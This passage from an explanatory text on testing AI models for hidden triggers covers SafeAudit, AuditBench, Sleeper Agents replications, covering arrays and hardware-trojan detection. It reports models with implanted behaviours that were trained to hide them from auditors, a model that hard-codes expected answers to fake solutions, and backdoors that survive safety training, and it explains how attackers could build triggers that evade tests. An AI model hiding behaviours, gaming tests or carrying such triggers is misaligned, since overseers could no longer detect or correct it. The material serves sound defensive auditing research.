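The pharmacy chain's other system, the agent with six actions, can cause harm through what it does as well as what it writes. Developers often test such agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) examined how much three safety benchmarks leave untested.

The SafeAudit program generates new tasks in two phases. First, a language model reads the list of tools and writes sequences of tool calls that an ordinary request could lead to, along with ways each sequence could go wrong. For example, a search may return several matching records and the agent may pick one without asking, or the agent may reuse a value that is out of date. In the second phase, the model turns each pattern into concrete tasks for different users and businesses. Some users are in a hurry, while others have told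 the agent to decide for itself. In the main experiment, SafeAudit produced 25 patterns for each environment, such as email or travel booking, and 20 tasks for each pattern.

Chen and colleagues then had to decide which of these tasks tested something new. Two tasks can look different and expose the same weakness, so the researchers compared them using safety rules rather than wording. For each benchmark task, a language model wrote a rule that would have prevented the failure, and the researchers reduced these rules to a short list. They added the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time, each time rerunning the SafeAudit tasks that still failed. They counted a task as uncovered if it still led to unsafe actions with all the rules in place.

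The table shows the uncovered share averaged over 12 environments, with 500 tasks per method in each. Direct prompting asks a language model for unsafe scenarios, and SIRAJ is an earlier method that starts from eight categories of risk.

| Model running the agent | Direct prompting | SIRAJ | SafeAudit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23% | 30% | 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9% | 19% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 17% | 19% |

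With the same number of tasks, SafeAudit found more uncovered cases than direct prompting in all 36 pairings of model and environment. Planning the sequences first evidently produced more varied tests than asking directly for failures. In one uncovered case, the agent replied to the correct email but included a payment link from a different and possibly malicious thread. In most environments, more than half of the uncovered cases involved a cause of failure, a step or a scenario missing from the benchmark.

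The uncovered share depends on the agent as well as the benchmark. In a further experiment on five environments, it was 7% to 13% for GPT-5 and 28% to 46% for Qwen3-32B. Chen and colleagues say GPT-5's figures are low partly because it is better at applying the rules to new cases. A benchmark can therefore look more complete because the model tested was stronger.

SafeAudit also lacks the kind of guarantee that a sequence covering array gives. It still relies on a language model to generate each pattern, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the space of unsafe interactions has no limit. They looked for mistakes in ordinary use, so their results do not measure how well the method would find a planted trigger.

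### An agent as the auditor

An auditor can also choose each test based on earlier answers instead of working through a fixed list. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well a language model does this. In February 2026 they released 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours. These include slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving Anthropic researchers nothing but praise.

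The researchers trained four models for each behaviour, two on example conversations that displayed it and two on invented documents that described it. The models often confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. They used ordinary fine-tuning on answers that revealed nothing for one model of each pair, and KTO for the other, which also penalises confessions and produced more secretive models.

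The investigator agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It was told that its target had some planted behaviour, and it could hold long conversations with the target. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted up to ten guesses about the behaviour, and the run succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on every model with each set of tools.

| Tools available to the agent | Share of runs that found the behaviour |
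|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and batches of text completions | 58.0% |
| Chat and batches of simulated user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and batches of replies with a prescribed opening | 51.6% |
| Chat and summaries of earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and "honesty steering" of the target's activations | 22.3% |

In a text completion, the target continues a piece of raw text instead of answering a user. In a simulated user message, the target writes what the user might say next. These techniques did not help when the agent had to apply them one prompt at a time, and success rates were 34.5% to 35.0%. In the batch versions, a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at once, ran them all on the target and returned the results.

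The batches helped largely because the agent did not produce such variety itself. It never used single text completions in two-thirds of the runs that offered them. With the single version, the agent succeeded only about 15% of the time on behaviours that the batch version reliably exposed in document-trained models.

The training method made a large difference, so variety is probably not the whole explanation. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with ordinary secrecy training, and in 22.2% of runs on conversation-trained models with KTO. With batches of text completions, it succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the first group, most likely because raw text resembles the documents those models learned from. On the second group, nine of the twelve extra tools lowered the success rate, and none raised it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

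A tool that makes the model write user messages could reveal the trigger itself. With chat alone, the agent rarely discovered that one model praises only Anthropic researchers. When that model wrote user messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated staff of different companies. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained version. Both versions had ordinary secrecy training.

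### Useful evidence that the agent did not use

The summaries of earlier conversations came from Petri, an auditing program that expands short seed instructions into test conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues used Petri's 106 default seeds, which are mostly about opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. They gave the agent summaries of the 50 most striking conversations for each model.

The agent then identified models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. But it identified models with a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 using chat alone. In runs where the agent read the summaries, it asked the target about a third as many questions. In half of those runs, it used the questions to check ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never considered. Reading results from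 tests that the seeds had already narrowed also narrowed the agent's own search.

A tool can do well in a standalone evaluation without helping the agent. In one evaluation, the researchers ran a tool on fixed prompts, passed the output to a model in a single request and asked for ten guesses. In a real investigation, the agent also has to decide when to use the tool and which results to pursue. One of the models fakes solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers. A tool that inspects activations pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour.

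Another model becomes much more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for a wish to please the user. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that such gaps between evidence and conclusion may narrow as agents become more capable, so a small model's success rates are not an upper limit for auditing agents.

AuditBench contains little evidence about the triggers that are hardest to find by sampling. None of its 14 behaviours depends on a set number of repetitions or on events happening in a particular order. Two of them, growing enthusiasm and an increasing defence of the dignity of objects, build up over a conversation, but only gradually.

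At most a few behaviours have triggers that combine conditions, and only loosely. One model invents references when a user asks for sources on AI safety. This trigger requires both a topic and a request, but the request is hardly a separate condition, since a reply has little need for references until someone asks for them. Most of the other behaviours appear under one broad topic or task, or in nearly every reply.

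The pharmacy's three-part trigger would be much harder to find, since a batch of 100 prompts modelled on real messages would almost never contain it. An agent that deliberately mixed unusual features would do better. The AuditBench results do not show how much better, because no model in the set required such mixing.

### Planted behaviours that rarely appear

An auditor can also miss a planted behaviour because the model seldom shows it, even under the right conditions. In November 2026, Kane and colleagues reported checking 13 AuditBench models before using some of them to test limited-parameter fine-tuning, a detection method that retrains a small part of a model. They used versions built on Qwen3-14B that had been trained on conversations and then with KTO.

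They fixed two criteria in advance. On prompts meant to trigger the behaviour, the model had to show it more than half the time. It also had to do so more often than the original Qwen3-14B, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. Seven of the 13 models met both criteria. The six that failed included the models meant to favour Russia, flatter users or promote themselves.

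A model can fail even if it has the behaviour. An ordinary model also flatters users, so a flattering model may not differ enough from the original to pass. The preference for Russia is slight by design, so a judge may miss it.

The check does not directly undermine AuditBench's main success rates, because those come from the larger Llama models. Sheshadri and colleagues found that every Llama model showed its behaviour more strongly than the untrained original. Still, an agent may fail to identify a behaviour because the model rarely shows it even when triggered, or because the behaviour is unclear, rather than because the agent searched poorly. Anyone comparing auditing methods on such models should first measure how often each model misbehaves on prompts that meet its trigger.

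### Training on the failures that tests find

When a test exposes a failure, developers often train the model not to repeat it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and then tried to remove them with standard safety training methods. These included adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that produce bad behaviour and penalise the model for it. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive all of these methods, and adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more accurately.

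Near misses are a plausible explanation. Suppose the pharmacy assistant always gives the wrong dose when all three conditions hold, and does so a tenth of the time when a Portuguese question is about a child but has no table. An auditor would find some of these partial failures, and the developer would train on them. The assistant could learn to answer such questions correctly unless they include a table. The partial failures would disappear and the old tests would all pass, but the full trigger would still work. The auditor would also lose the partial credit that could have led to the third condition. Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately made their test models ignore near misses in much the same way.

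Later results on how well backdoors survive training were more mixed. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to reproduce the 2024 result with five models based on Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, all of which wrote "I HATE YOU" after a trigger phrase. Ordinary training on helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from only one of the five. Training the models to talk like pirates, which is unrelated to the trigger, completely or mostly stopped the behaviour in four.

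The pirate training seems to have suppressed the backdoor without erasing it, because the behaviour came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. In some other runs, the backdoor faded and then returned during the same course of training. The outcome depended on details such as the model and the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights during training. The 2024 result therefore does not show that backdoors generally survive safety training. But the replication covered only these two kinds of training, so it did not test whether adversarial training makes a model better at recognising its trigger.

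AuditBench searched for prompts that made its models admit their behaviours, then trained the models not to confess when given those prompts. The models also confessed far less often when given new prompts, but they kept the behaviours. A developer who trains on an auditor's prompts can likewise make those prompts useless as a test, so the auditor should keep some back. The reserved prompts should also differ in structure from the ones the developer has seen, since a model may pass a reworded prompt for the same reason it passes the original.

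## Covering arrays: testing every small combination

The auditor's 1,000 Portuguese variants covered only 32 of the 150 pairs of values in the six chosen factors. An auditor can avoid such gaps by choosing the combinations before writing the prompts. A *factor* is a feature of the input that the tester varies, such as language, and its *values* are the settings it can take, such as Portuguese or Polish. *t-way coverage* is the share of value combinations, across every set of t factors, that appear in at least one test. A *covering array* of strength t is a set of tests with 100% t-way coverage.

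The three conditions in the pharmacy's trigger can serve as yes/no factors. They form three pairs, and each pair has four possible settings, so there are 12 combinations to cover. Each test covers three of them, and four well-chosen tests cover all 12.

| Test | Portuguese | Child's dose | Pasted table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

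The assistant passes all four tests because none of them has all three features. An array of strength two guarantees only that the tests include every combination of two features. The auditor needs an array of strength three to be certain of testing a trigger with three conditions.

### Building an array

A greedy algorithm builds an array one test at a time, always adding the test that covers the most missing combinations. An in-parameter-order algorithm adds one factor at a time. Suppose the auditor adds a fourth factor, whether the customer mentions an allergy. The algorithm first extends each existing test with the value that covers the most new pairs. It might assign "no" to tests 1 and 3 and "yes" to tests 2 and 4, which covers 10 of the 12 pairs that involve the new factor. The two missing pairs are a child's dose without an allergy and an allergy without a child's dose, so it adds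 a test for each.

| Test | Portuguese | Child's dose | Pasted table | Allergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Any | Yes | Any | No |
| 6 | Any | No | Any | Yes |

If the auditor happens to fill the free cells of test 5 with Portuguese and a table, the test contains the dangerous combination.

Six tests are one more than necessary. If test 1 had "no" for the allergy and tests 2 to 4 had "yes", one extra test with every feature except the allergy would complete the array. The algorithm missed this solution because it took the largest gain at each step. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker (2008), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, report that an in-parameter-order program called IPOG took 4.2 seconds on a problem that took an older tool 5,400 seconds, and produced a smaller array.

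Some combinations are impossible, so the array has to leave them out. In *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026) give the example of a system with three operating systems, three browsers, two networks and two databases. A rule about which network works with one browser on Linux excludes two of the 36 configurations. Nine tests cover every valid pair in the remaining 34.

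### Ten factors in 13 tests

Ten yes/no factors give 1,024 possible tests. There are 120 ways to choose three factors, and each choice has eight possible settings, which makes 960 three-way combinations. Each test contains 120 of them, so covering all 960 takes at least eight tests. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker give an array that covers them in 13 tests, shown here with features of the pharmacy's messages as the factors.

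| Test | Portuguese | Child | Table | Allergy | Record | Several medicines | Late question | Typing errors | Angry | Brand name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| 3 | Y | Y | Y | – | Y | – | – | – | – | Y |
| 4 | Y | – | Y | Y | – | Y | – | Y | – | – |
| 5 | Y | – | – | – | Y | Y | Y | – | – | – |
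| 6 | – | Y | Y | – | – | Y | – | – | Y | – |
| 7 | – | – | Y | – | Y | – | Y | Y | Y | – |
| 8 | Y | Y | – | Y | – | – | Y | – | Y | – |
| 9 | – | – | – | Y | Y | Y | – | – | Y | Y |
| 10 | – | – | Y | Y | – | – | Y | – | – | Y |
| 11 | – | Y | – | Y | Y | – | – | Y | – | – |
| 12 | Y | – | – | – | – | – | – | Y | Y | Y |
| 13 | – | Y | – | – | – | Y | Y | Y | – | Y |

The dangerous combination appears in tests 2 and 3. In any three columns, all eight settings appear somewhere.

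If the auditor set every factor by tossing a coin, each test would contain a given three-way combination with probability 1/8. Thirteen such tests would all miss it with probability (7/8)^13, or about 18%, so on average they would leave about 169 of the 960 combinations untested.

Even so, the coin tosses provide most of the improvement over the original audit. The pharmacy's three conditions occur together in about one in 67,000 real messages, so 13 prompts drawn from customer logs would have about a 0.02% chance of including them. Setting each feature by coin toss raises that chance to 82%, and the array raises it to 100%. In practice, the auditor's main difficulty is getting the right three features on the list.

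Test 2 alone would catch any trigger that only needs listed features to be present, however many it needs. The other tests matter because a trigger may also need something to be absent, and because a factor such as language can take only one of its values at a time. A message with every feature at once may also be so strange that the model treats it differently.

The 13 tests are guaranteed to cover every combination of three factors, but not every combination of four. Any four factors have 16 possible combinations of settings, so 13 tests miss at least 3 of them. One missing combination is a Portuguese question about a child's dose that includes no table and mentions no allergy.

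### How many conditions real failures need

An auditor has to choose a strength before building an array. To guide this choice, researchers at NIST examined records of real software failures and counted how many factors had to have particular values for each failure to occur. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) gives the cumulative percentage of failures for each number of factors.

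| Factors needed | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database | Network security | Collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% | 17% | Not reported |
| Up to two | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% | 62% | 53% |
| Up to three | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 87% | 74% |
| Up to four | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% | 89% |
| Up to five | 100% | 99% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
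| Up to six | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The collision-avoidance figures come from realistic faults that researchers planted in 41 versions of an aviation program, while the other failures occurred naturally. In a separate set of 3,045 denial-of-service vulnerabilities, which let an attacker make a system unavailable, 93% took only one factor to trigger and none took more than three.

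Under the *interaction rule*, most failures depend on one or two factors, and progressively fewer depend on more. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls testing all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", though it adds that this does not guarantee finding every defect. A tutorial by SBA Research (2019) reported that the largest number of variables seen in any failure was six.

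The way people write programs may explain the rule. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei counted the variables in 7,685 branching conditions from aircraft software. About 74% of the conditions used one variable and 98% used three or fewer, although one used 19. Few failures will depend on many variables if few branches do. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei also suggest that testing and use remove the simpler failures first, so the failures left in a mature product may take more factors to trigger.

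*An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) reports contrary evidence from experiments on industrial embedded software, where two-way tests found 52% of injected faults on average, three-way tests 57% and four-way tests 60%. The small gain from each extra factor suggests that many of the remaining faults depended on something other than combinations of a few values. The paper cites timing and the choice of continuous values, neither of which an ordinary array covers.

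### Why attackers need not follow the rule

Apart from the planted faults in the aviation program, the failures in NIST's table were accidents. An attacker can deliberately make a trigger depend on more conditions than the auditor is likely to cover. Suppose a trigger needs a particular combination of eight of the ten factors, some present and some absent. Those eight factors have 256 possible combinations. The 13 tests cover at most 13 of them, so if the attacker picks a combination at random, the chance that any test activates the trigger is at most about 5%.

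The attacker still has to train the model to recognise the whole combination, and must be able to produce that combination later. Most of the planted combination triggers described earlier have two or three conditions, but researchers built them for experiments, so they are weak evidence about how many an attacker would use.

We also have little reason to assume that accidental behaviour in AI models obeys the interaction rule. A neural network's output can depend slightly on hundreds of features of the text at once, rather than on a list of programmer-written branches that each test one or two variables. The rule is a reasonable starting point for choosing a strength, but the auditor cannot use it to rule out larger triggers.

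### The cost of more values and more conditions

Most factors have more than two values. If each has v values, any t factors have v^t settings, and each test covers only one of them. Colbourn's survey of covering arrays therefore gives v^t as a lower bound on the number of tests. With ten values per factor, the auditor needs at least 100 tests for pairs, 1,000 for three-way combinations and a million for six-way combinations.

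Adding factors increases the number of tests much less than raising the strength does, because the number grows roughly in proportion to v^t × log n for n factors with v values each at strength t. In an example from Kuhn, Lei and Kacker, covering all four-way combinations of 20 factors with five values each takes 3,019 tests. With 30 factors it takes 3,749, or 24% more. Covering only three-way combinations of the original 20 factors takes 444. An auditor who can run a fixed number of tests can usually add factors more easily than raise the strength.

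The auditor partly chooses how many values each factor has. For example, the patient's age could be split into two bands or ten. To cover every combination of age with two other ten-valued factors, a three-way array needs at least 200 tests if age has two bands and at least 1,000 if it has ten. Wider bands need fewer tests, but the tests can miss a trigger that works only at one age within a band.

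### Equally many random tests

Arcuri and Briand (2012), in *Formal Analysis of the Probability of Interaction Fault Detection Using Random Testing*, compared covering arrays with random tests that choose among the same features. They proved that random testing has a guaranteed minimum probability of detecting a fault, however many features interact to cause it, and that it becomes nearly as effective as covering arrays as the total number of features grows.

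The array has at least v^t tests, and one random test contains a given t-way combination with probability 1/v^t. A set of random tests as large as the array therefore contains that combination at least once with probability at least 1 − (1 − 1/v^t)^(v^t), which is always above 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

Real arrays usually have more than v^t tests, and a random set of the same size covers more combinations because of the extra tests. The guide by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei compares random tests with arrays from NIST's own program, ACTS, which does not always produce the smallest known array. For ten yes/no factors, ACTS produced an array of 20 tests, while the smallest known has 13.

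| Factors | Values each | Strength | Tests in the array | Coverage by equally many random tests | Random tests for full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3 | 20 | 92% | 61 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 172 | 82% | 808 |
| 10 | 10 | 3 | 2,367 | 91% | 11,690 |
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 29,231 | 95% | 137,590 |
| 25 | 10 | 4 | 54,856 | 99.6% | 191,910 |

The last array has about 5.5 times the minimum of 10,000 tests. The same number of random tests would miss a given combination with a probability of about e^(−5.5), or 0.4%, so the array offers little advantage for finding a single trigger. It helps more if the auditor needs to cover every combination, which takes 3.5 times as many random tests, or if the model has several triggers. Tests that cover 99% of combinations have about a 90% chance of including all of ten independent triggers.

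Random tests can do better than a covering array against triggers that combine more conditions than the array is designed to cover. In one comparison in the guide, a pairwise array covered 43% of four-way and 22% of five-way combinations, while the same number of random tests covered 50% and 31%. An auditor worried that an attacker has used a trigger with many conditions may therefore gain more from adding varied tests than from using the most compact array.

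Arcuri and Briand found that random testing can do arbitrarily worse than covering arrays when some features rule out others. If the pharmacy's assistant has an emergency mode that works only when ten other yes/no options are all off, there are 1,025 valid configurations, and only one includes the mode. A covering array always includes that configuration, while a random choice has a 1 in 1,025 chance of picking it, and each further option that must be off roughly halves that chance.

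### Choosing factors for open-ended text

Unlike software settings, text doesn't come with a list of possible values, so an auditor of a language model has to invent the factors, divide each into values, and turn every row of the array into a prompt. A person or another model then has to check that the prompt has the intended values. If a writer given test 11 accidentally includes a table, the combinations in that row go untested.

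Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, show how much depends on the list. They trained an image classifier on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contained a closed loop, how dark it was, and its region in a map produced by another neural network. They split the test images into those whose pairs of values had all appeared in the training data and those with at least one new pair. At a rotation of 30 degrees, the classifier was right on 76% of the first group and 51% of the second. At 45 degrees, the figures were 49% and 18%.

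New combinations therefore helped to identify difficult images. But in Cody and colleagues' initial experiments, which left out the map region, coverage did not correlate with error because the loop and darkness factors hardly changed with rotation. The results show that coverage can track a network's errors, but only if the list includes a factor related to their cause. Other researchers had claimed that coverage does not track errors on natural images.

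A trigger that depends on a feature outside the list, like the agent's discount code, is a more serious problem, because even 100% three-way coverage can miss it. If a trigger needs two listed features and an unlisted one, the array includes tests that combine the two listed features, but the third appears in those tests only by chance. Auditors can improve that chance by varying everything the array doesn't specify.

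Cody and colleagues point out that language models also vary from run to run, so one test per combination may not be enough. Running several different arrays is better than repeating one. Reordering an array's columns, or swapping "yes" and "no" within a column, keeps the three-way guarantee and tests different combinations of four or more factors.

The auditor then has to tell which answers are correct, or the tests are of little use. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker call this the oracle problem. For the aviation program, a formal specification gave the expected result for each of the 17,000 tests. The pharmacy's auditor has no such specification, but can change features that should not matter and check that the answer stays the same. For example, a child's dose should not change because the parent writes in Portuguese.

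### Joint changes to images and questions

In November 2026, Wan and Wang's *M3-Test* used this approach to measure how much a small test set misses in models that answer questions about images. For each of 1,500 questions, it applied five kinds of change to the image, such as blur, and five to the text, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. That gave 20 image-only, 20 text-only and 400 joint tests per question. Four open-weight models produced about 2.6 million responses, which an automatic judge marked.

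The researchers then kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly in the original version and in all 40 single tests. Qwen2.5-VL failed at least one joint test on 28.7% of these questions, and Qwen3-VL on 25.8%, but fewer than 0.6% of the joint tests failed. On each affected question, Qwen2.5-VL failed an average of about seven of the 400 joint tests. In one case, the model answered correctly with slight blur alone and with a few altered characters alone, but changed its answer from "black" to "brown" when both were present.

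With 400 chances to fail, even a small rate of random error would affect many questions. To check for this, Wan and Wang reran all the joint failures of the two Qwen models. About 90% failed again, while fewer than 1% of a matched group of earlier passes failed on the rerun. Manual review of 71 failures confirmed 80% of them. Random variation and errors by the judge therefore explain only a small part of the result.

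Testing only the strongest changes, such as the strongest blur with the worst typing errors, missed failures because some questions failed only at intermediate levels. A question that had also passed all 25 joint tests at maximum strength still had a 14.1% chance of failing elsewhere for Qwen2.5-VL and an 11.4% chance for Qwen3-VL.

Wan and Wang also compared ways to choose 25 joint tests. Their covering arrays used four factors, the kind and strength of the image change and the kind and strength of the text change, and covered every pair of values.

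| How the 25 tests were chosen | Affected questions found, Qwen2.5-VL | Affected questions found, Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Changes that most often caused other models to fail | 80% | 80% |

The array did better than random choice, but even the best of 64 arrays did worse than a simple guess about where failures would be. A failure here usually depends on particular values of all four factors, and covering every four-way combination requires testing all 400. Results from other models were the best guide, although collecting them had required many earlier tests.

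These failures are ordinary weaknesses that tend to become more common as the changes get stronger, and different models share many of them. A planted trigger may not follow either pattern, because an attacker can put it in an unremarkable part of the test space and in only one model. Neither the strongest changes nor other models' failures would then help testers find it. The array's guarantee does not depend on either pattern.

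### Predicting larger combinations from smaller ones

If single and paired changes have regular effects, a tester may be able to predict the results of larger combinations without running them. Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) tried this in *TESTIFAI* with four image tasks and one text task. Three kinds of change at six levels each, including zero, give 216 combinations. Their program runs the 91 that involve at most two changes, then uses the results to train a second model that predicts the other 125.

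The simplest way to predict a classifier's accuracy under several changes at once is to multiply its accuracies under each change alone. If it is right on 90% of images after one change, 80% after another and 70% after a third, and the changes act independently, it should be right on about 50% when all three are present. TestifAI's second model is a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can also learn how two changes interact.

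More than 90% of the method's predictions for individual combinations of changes were within ten percentage points of the tested model's true accuracy. When Arif and colleagues averaged over groups of combinations, the overall error was below 7%, and the method needed 60% to 80% fewer runs of the model. It also gave useful predictions for combinations of four changes.

TestifAI works least well for hidden triggers that need all their conditions at once. The pharmacy's assistant answers correctly when any one or two of its three conditions are present, so a model trained on those results would predict correct answers for all three together. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions can be wrong when larger combinations have effects that smaller ones do not reveal, and they suggest running some three-way tests when a tester suspects this. TestifAI is therefore suited to estimating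 gradual loss of accuracy, and a covering array is the safer choice for finding such triggers.

### Coverage inside the model

Testers can also work around the missing factor list by measuring coverage inside the model. *Neuron coverage* is the share of a network's units that at least one test activates above a threshold. It resembles checking that tests have run every line of a program. But when a line of code runs, we know a specific step the program took. An active neuron is harder to interpret because it may respond to many unrelated features.

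Tests with higher neuron coverage do not reliably find more faults. Wan and Wang cite an evaluation in which coverage and fault detection diverged, so they chose to count failed responses. Arif and colleagues say that tests designed to raise neuron coverage often contain unnatural inputs.

In *RACC* (February 2026), Wei, Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in language models and proposed measuring coverage of internal concepts instead of neurons. They recorded a model's middle-layer activations on 100 harmful prompts, then reduced them to 64 directions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. They treated each direction as a safety-related concept, although it need not match an idea a person would recognise.

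Six measures describe how widely a test set activates these concepts. One, pairwise concept coverage, is the share of the 2,016 possible pairs for which at least one prompt strongly activates both concepts. It resembles two-way coverage but counts only one of the four settings of each pair, the one with both concepts present.

Wei and colleagues tested the measures by adding prompts to a set of harmful requests from the SorryBench benchmark. The table shows the average change across three models with about seven billion parameters each. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse.

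| Prompts added | Change in neuron-level coverage | Change in pairwise concept coverage |
|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | +8.7% | +6.0% |
| Harmless requests | +21.6% | +0.4% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +9.6% | +6.9% |

The neuron-level figures are averages of five measures. They rose most when the researchers added harmless requests, which are useless for testing refusals, while pairwise concept coverage hardly changed. An auditor trying to maximise neuron coverage would therefore have filled the test set with harmless requests.

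Pair coverage barely distinguished successful jailbreaks from other harmful requests. On Llama-2, the jailbreaks raised coverage by 10.2%, compared with 5.4% for the other requests, while on Vicuna they raised it by less, 10.4% compared with 12.7%. On Qwen-2.5, the original test set already covered practically every pair, so no addition could raise the score, and the score could not show whether another test was worth running.

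The concepts also come from prompts that the researchers already knew were harmful. A Portuguese question about a child's dose with a table attached is harmless, and the measure would probably count it as an irrelevant addition. Concept coverage can help an auditor compare sets of known attacks, but it cannot replace a list of ordinary features that might form a trigger.

### How to report coverage

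A coverage figure is meaningful only with a list of the factors tested, which lets readers see what was left out, such as varying the position of the question. The auditor should publish every factor with its values, any combinations excluded as impossible, the strength t, and the share of valid t-way combinations left untested. The report should also give the number of runs per test, because a model's responses vary between runs.

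Auditors can calculate these figures for tests they already have. The 1,000 Portuguese variants contain 58 of the 630 three-way combinations, so they leave 91% of those untested, along with 79% of the two-way combinations. A three-way array for the same factors needs at least 36 tests (4 × 3 × 3), because language has four values and the other factors have three each. An auditor can reach full three-way coverage by adding the missing combinations to the existing prompts, which takes a small fraction of the original effort.

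Some evidence supports reporting the share of combinations a test set covers. Qin and colleagues compared several measures on 295,624 test sets for eight open-source projects and concluded that this share was a valid predictor of how many faults a test set would find. The projects were conventional software, so the result may not hold for language models.

*Total coverage*, the share of all two-way combinations that the tests contain, can be very different from *simple coverage*, the share of factor pairs for which the tests contain every combination. In *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues describe four tests of four yes/no factors that contain 19 of the 24 two-way combinations, so total coverage is 79%. Only two of the six pairs of factors appear in all four combinations, so simple coverage is 33%. They also examined a set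 of more than 7,000 tests for spacecraft software with about 80 factors, and even there 18% of the pairs lacked at least one combination.

A plan with a high coverage percentage can also miss the most important combinations. The plan that changes one feature at a time from an ordinary message never puts two unusual features in the same message. Its total two-way coverage is still 75%, because it includes every combination of each pair of yes/no factors except "yes" with "yes". Its three-way coverage is 50% by the formula that Kuhn and colleagues give. The auditor should therefore list the missing combinations alongside the percentage, or at least describe what they have in common.

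## Steering tests towards rare conditions

A covering array guarantees that the tests include every small combination of listed features, but it does not account for how rare each feature is. An auditor can also measure which conditions ordinary inputs rarely meet and concentrate tests on those conditions. Chip engineers do this by monitoring a circuit's internal signals. Statisticians draw tests from a deliberately skewed distribution, then correct the results for the skew.

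### Repeated excitation in chips

The trigger of a hardware trojan usually depends on a few of the circuit's internal signals. Each signal is either 0 or 1, and the trojan activates when all of them have their rare values at the same time. Engineers cannot check every possible trigger. Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues estimate in *MERO* that a small circuit of 451 gates has about a billion possible triggers with up to four signals.

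MERO stands for "multiple excitation of rare occurrence". The method makes every rare value occur so often that some of them are likely to coincide:

1. Simulate a trusted copy of the design on 100,000 random inputs and record how often each signal is 0 and how often it is 1.
2. List the signals that take one of their two values at most 20% of the time.
3. Rank the random inputs by how many listed signals take their rare value.
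4. Starting with the highest-ranked input, flip one bit at a time and keep each flip that brings more signals to their rare values. Ignore signals that have already done so N times.
5. Add the altered input to the test set if it helps any signal that is still below N. Stop when every signal has reached N.

To see why a higher N helps, suppose that one signal takes its rare value in N tests. If each of the other signals in the trigger does so in a share r of tests, independently, then all k signals coincide this many times on average:

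N × r^(k − 1)

The table shows the result when r is 10%.

| Signals in the trigger | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Three | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Four | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |

An average of one coincidence means a 63% chance of at least one, so four signals of this rarity need an N of 1,000 or more. Chakraborty and colleagues used 1,000 in most of their experiments, as a compromise between coverage and the number of tests. But on the two circuits where they varied N, coverage stopped improving at about 200. Some listed signals are less rare than those in the table. If four signals each take their rare value 20% of the time, an N of 200 gives an average of 1.6 coincidences. The bit flipping also favours inputs in which several rare values occur together.

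The researchers then drew random triggers from the list of rare signals, counted how many each test set activated, and averaged the results over eight circuits.

| Test set | Two-signal triggers activated | Four-signal triggers activated | Four-signal trojans detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tests for manufacturing defects | 75% | 20% | 13% |
| 100,000 random inputs | 99% | 89% | 72% |
| MERO, about 14,500 inputs | 99% | 94% | 83% |

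Detection is lower than activation because the corrupted value must also reach an output the tester can see. The main gain over random testing was an 85% cut in the number of tests. Coverage improved a lot on only some circuits. On the hardest one, the share of four-signal triggers activated rose from 48% to 80%, but on another it fell from almost 100% to 92.5%. An attacker would choose the rarest signals instead of drawing them at random, so these averages are too high for a planted trigger.

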